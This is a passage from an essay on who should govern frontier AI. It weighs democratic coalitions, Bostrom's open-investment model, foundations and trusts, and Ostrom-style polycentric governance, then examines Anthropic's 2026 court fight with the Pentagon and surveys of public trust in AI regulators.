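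Counting in multiples is a strange way to value representation, because it makes going from one ruler to ten worth as much as going from 800 million voters to 8 billion. Forethought wants the coalition to share the benefits with other countries and promise to respect their sovereignty, but those countries would have to trust a coalition that no longer had anything to fear from them. The more convincing argument for the coalition is that the United States is very unlikely to accept an equal vote with everyone else, so the realistic alternative to a group of democracies may be one country acting alone.

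Elected governments can also ignore their own voters. Austin notes that in September 2026, President Trump warned AI companies that they could face criminal and regulatory action for slowing down. She cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Elections cover hundreds of issues, so a government can win one while opposing most voters on AI. Still, voters can replace a government over AI if they care enough, which they cannot do to a company or a foundation.

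A government project would also need skilled people, and companies employ most of them. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), about 70% of people who finish a doctorate in AI now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. A government could hire the companies or seize them, but either way it would depend on their staff.

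### Companies and their investors

The usual case for leaving decisions to companies is that they understand the technology and must compete for customers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes a more ambitious case, in which the public takes part by owning the companies.

In one version of his model, a single AGI company sells shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of its home country. No country could hold more than a set limit, such as 20%. Charities that exist to benefit humanity would ideally hold a significant stake. The host government, probably the United States, would keep its power to regulate the company and block unsafe products. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes.

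Investors would need reasons to believe that promise. The company could put some of its data centres in other countries, so that the United States could not seize everything. Bostrom also describes a system of cryptographic keys that keeps the data centres running only while enough countries send a regular signal. If enough countries thought the United States had cheated them, they could shut the data centres down by withholding the signal.

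Bostrom thinks this is more workable than a national project or a new international organisation, mainly because it relies on property and company law that investors already trust. Governments would not have to find huge sums or spend years negotiating a treaty. The companies' current owners would resist it less than nationalisation. Powerful people in rival countries would own shares in the project, which would give them a reason not to sabotage it and perhaps less reason to race against it. Both the company and the host government would also have to agree before anything dangerous went ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's agreement.

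Buying influence favours the rich, and Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little. He responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it.

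This comparison works for profits but much less well for control. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and says founders might receive the class with the most votes. With those illustrative numbers, founders who held 1% of the shares would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares.

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was a partial test of whether wider ownership of an AI company also spreads control over it. People around the world can now buy a share of the company's profits, as Bostrom hoped, but control has not spread much because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust still choose the directors between them.

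Readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online objected that his model would make founders and early investors extremely rich for work that, in these readers' view, had endangered everyone. They thought this was unfair and would encourage others to race. Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to confiscate wealth from people who followed the existing rules, but that governments could still tax it, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on personal gains above $1 trillion. Some readers wanted founders to accept fixed salaries, or to pledge to give up some of their power on the condition that their rivals signed the pledge too.

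Taxes deal with part of the unfairness but hardly change the incentive to race, since a founder who keeps most of a trillion dollars still has a strong reason to hurry. Another reader warned that the arrangement might never end. Bostrom intends it for the period before AI far surpasses people, but the richest company in history would be well placed to block whatever was meant to replace it.

Others doubted that foreigners would trust any American promise. Bostrom pointed out that they still buy American assets in large quantities, which suggests that they trust American property law more than American diplomacy. That is fair for ordinary investments, but AGI would give a government a stronger reason to break its word than any government has had before.

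The double veto is the model's best feature, but it protects the public only if the company or the government wants to stop. In September 2026 the American government was threatening companies that slowed down, so if a company also wanted to go faster, neither would have used its veto.

### Non-state stewards

A steward could, in principle, want to stop when both a company and its government wanted to continue. Its defenders claim that it can hire experts and let them speak freely, plan for decades because it faces neither elections nor quarterly results, and mediate between rival nations in a way that no government can.

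The International Committee of the Red Cross is the best example of neutrality. It is a private association under Swiss law, yet it visits prisoners of war on both sides of a conflict because each side accepts that it is not working for the other. It has earned this trust since 1863, and the Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, give it a formal role. The main stewards of frontier AI, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, have neither a long record of neutrality nor a formal role in a treaty. Both are American bodies attached to American companies, and officials in Beijing have no reason to regard either as neutral.

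The political philosopher Rob Reich asks in *Just Giving* (2018) why a democracy should tolerate large foundations, which answer to neither voters nor customers. A donor's instructions can bind a foundation long after the donor dies. The public also helps fund the foundation, because tax relief covers roughly a third of a large gift from a rich American. Wealthy donors therefore get unusual influence over public affairs, partly funded by other taxpayers.

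Reich nevertheless defends foundations, and he sees their lack of accountability as an advantage. Companies rarely pay for experiments that might produce nothing for 20 years, and politicians avoid them because voters punish failure. A foundation can wait that long and risk failure. The public can then adopt successful experiments through government, and the foundation can stop the ones that fail.

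Andrew Carnegie's libraries fit this account well. Carnegie paid for nearly 1,700 library buildings in the United States, usually on condition that the town supplied the land and promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost each year on running it. Towns could refuse, and some did.

Reich's defence depends on someone else having the final say, so it works for only some of what AI stewards do. A foundation could spend ten years developing safety tests or trying out citizens' assemblies, and governments could then use the results or ignore them. Controlling the release of a model is different, because once a company has released the model's weights, nobody can vote to take them back.

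In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can be objectionable even when it benefits people. Donors may gain power over public questions that other citizens lack, and they may treat the people they help as unable to judge their own interests. Suppose an AI company's fund paid displaced workers a generous income only if they finished a course the fund had chosen. The workers might be better off and still reasonably resent having had no say.

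The usual reply is that people in need care more about the help than about who provides it. This is often true in an emergency, but it is less convincing for a permanent institution, which has time to ask people what they want. A steward could reduce the problem by giving money without conditions, or by letting the people affected choose some of its board. Either change would take away some of the freedom from outside pressure that its defenders value.

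### Several centres and no single authority

If each candidate has serious faults, one response is to let them restrain one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that such arrangements can work. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described many communities that had used their own rules to preserve the pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems they shared. Economists had often assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state took it over or someone divided it into private property.

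For centuries, the Swiss village of Törbel barred families from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

Ostrom and her colleagues found that small American police forces often served residents at least as well as large ones, and more cheaply. She concluded that many overlapping decision-making centres can be better than one, because people close to a problem understand it, different places can try different solutions, and one centre's mistake does not spread to the rest. She later applied this idea to climate change in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) and urged cities, companies and countries to act without waiting for a global treaty.

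A polycentric approach to AI would use all the institutions that already exist, including company boards, regulators, courts, insurers, foundations and outside testers. None of them would need to be wise or trustworthy all the time, as long as the others could notice its failures and respond. This is the only one of the four answers that does not require anyone to hand over power first. Chesterman observes that major international institutions have usually been created only after a catastrophe. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A single authority for AI may not be created until there is a comparable catastrophe.

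The main objection is that nobody could stop a race. Törbel's villagers knew one another and could count cows, but AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, and some of them are on opposite sides of the world. Ostrom herself warned that scattered climate policies could push polluting activity into places with weaker rules, and that some people would enjoy the benefits without contributing.

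Partial cooperation is also less useful for AI than for the climate. The planet warms more slowly even if only half the world's countries cut their emissions. But if four companies hold back a model that could help someone start a pandemic and a fifth releases an equivalent, most of the benefit of holding back is lost. If each of five companies independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.

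Supporters can answer that a single authority might order a race instead of stopping one, with nobody left to resist. They can add that Ostrom never argued for leaving everything to local groups. The successful communities she studied usually had governments above them that recognised their rules, and she thought larger systems needed several layers of governance. For AI, this would mean that many centres would decide most questions, with one firm limit, backed by states, on a short list of the most dangerous acts.

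So far the United States has offered something much weaker. Austin points out that the White House accord of September 2026 gives companies federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards. This looks like partial protection from antitrust law. But the administration could still use that law against companies that agreed to slow down, so the many centres can coordinate only on what the president supports.

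### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over military AI forced a company, a government and the courts to say who they thought should decide how it is used. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

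Anthropic claimed the right to decide what it would sell. Dario Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company's case on weapons was about engineering, since it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake might kill people. Its case on surveillance went beyond engineering to a judgement about what the law ought to be, because it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws.

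The Pentagon claimed the right to decide on every lawful use. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems, or he might treat it as indispensable and use an emergency law to make it provide Claude without the limits.

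Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
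| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What it reviewed | The president's order, the ban on contractors and one supply-chain designation | A second designation, under a 2018 law on procurement security |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The government, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it and gave it no chance to respond first | Hegseth stayed within the powers that Congress gave him |

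Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. The government's remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, but also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

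The appeals court deferred much more to the government. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that the majority regarded balancing the risks of new technology as part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The two judges in the majority, both Trump appointees, had questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

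In both cases, the judges had to decide what a government may do to a supplier that says no, not who should set the limits on AI in war. Their answers matter to stewards because a foundation or trust that told its company to refuse a military contract could expose that company to the same treatment.

As December began, the dispute was unresolved and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stood. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in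 three major cases since 2018. Earlier, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential technology creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic had been naive. As the podcaster Robert Wiblin summarises his argument, if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, any company building it is also building a rival to the US military, and no government could realistically be expected to accept that.

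Wiblin disagreed, and also answered the charge that supporters of democracy were hypocrites to cheer for a company. He thinks they can care about both who authorises a decision and what results from it, and weigh one against the other. Someone who fears mass surveillance may be glad that Anthropic refused and still wish the refusal had come from Congress.

Sanders and Schneier (2026) take a similar view in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. They warn against treating the affair as proof that one AI company is more ethical than another, and call for repairs to democratic institutions instead. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might now make them a supply-chain risk.

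Thayer is right that a private company should not set military policy, but refusing to sell something is a much smaller power. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought from a competitor. Instead, it tried to cut Anthropic off from all Pentagon contractors, using an elected government's authority to make an example of a critic, which is what people who distrust state power expect.

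No steward had a formal role in the dispute. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and Anthropic's own trust has no authority over individual contracts. A trusted independent tester could have helped with half of the dispute by measuring how often Claude picks the wrong target. Both sides needed to know that, and neither had reason to accept the other's answer. The other half, about surveillance, concerned how much privacy Americans should have from their own government, and no foundation or testing institute has any special right to decide that.

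### Whom the public trusts

Surveys from 2025 found little confidence in either companies or governments, and much more in independent experts.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | 5,410 American adults, August 2024 | How much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly | 62% had little or none in the government; 59% had little or none in companies |
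| Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | How much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively | In the typical country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025) | About 3,100 American adults, spring 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety | 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or companies |
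| Gallup and Bentley University (2025) | About 3,000 American adults, May 2025 | How much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% said "some" or "a lot" |

Trust varied widely by country. In Pew's international survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans. Low trust in both the United States and China supports the case for a neutral body, but also suggests that people elsewhere would be wary of a steward based in San Francisco.

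Pollsters in 2026 mostly asked whether anyone should regulate AI, not who should. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and the *Wall Street Journal* poll found 57% in favour of immediate federal regulation. The Quinnipiac wording includes a drawback, but not one that most people expect to affect them. A question about higher prices or a delayed medicine might have produced a smaller majority.

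The word "independent" probably accounts for some of the enthusiasm as well. People know what governments and companies are like, but Gallup didn't specify who would choose or pay the experts, so respondents had to imagine them. Support might fall if the question described a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had set up and financed. These surveys are good evidence that Americans want someone other than the companies to test AI. They did not cover whether those experts should be able to overrule an elected government, which a person could easily oppose while still wanting them to test AI.
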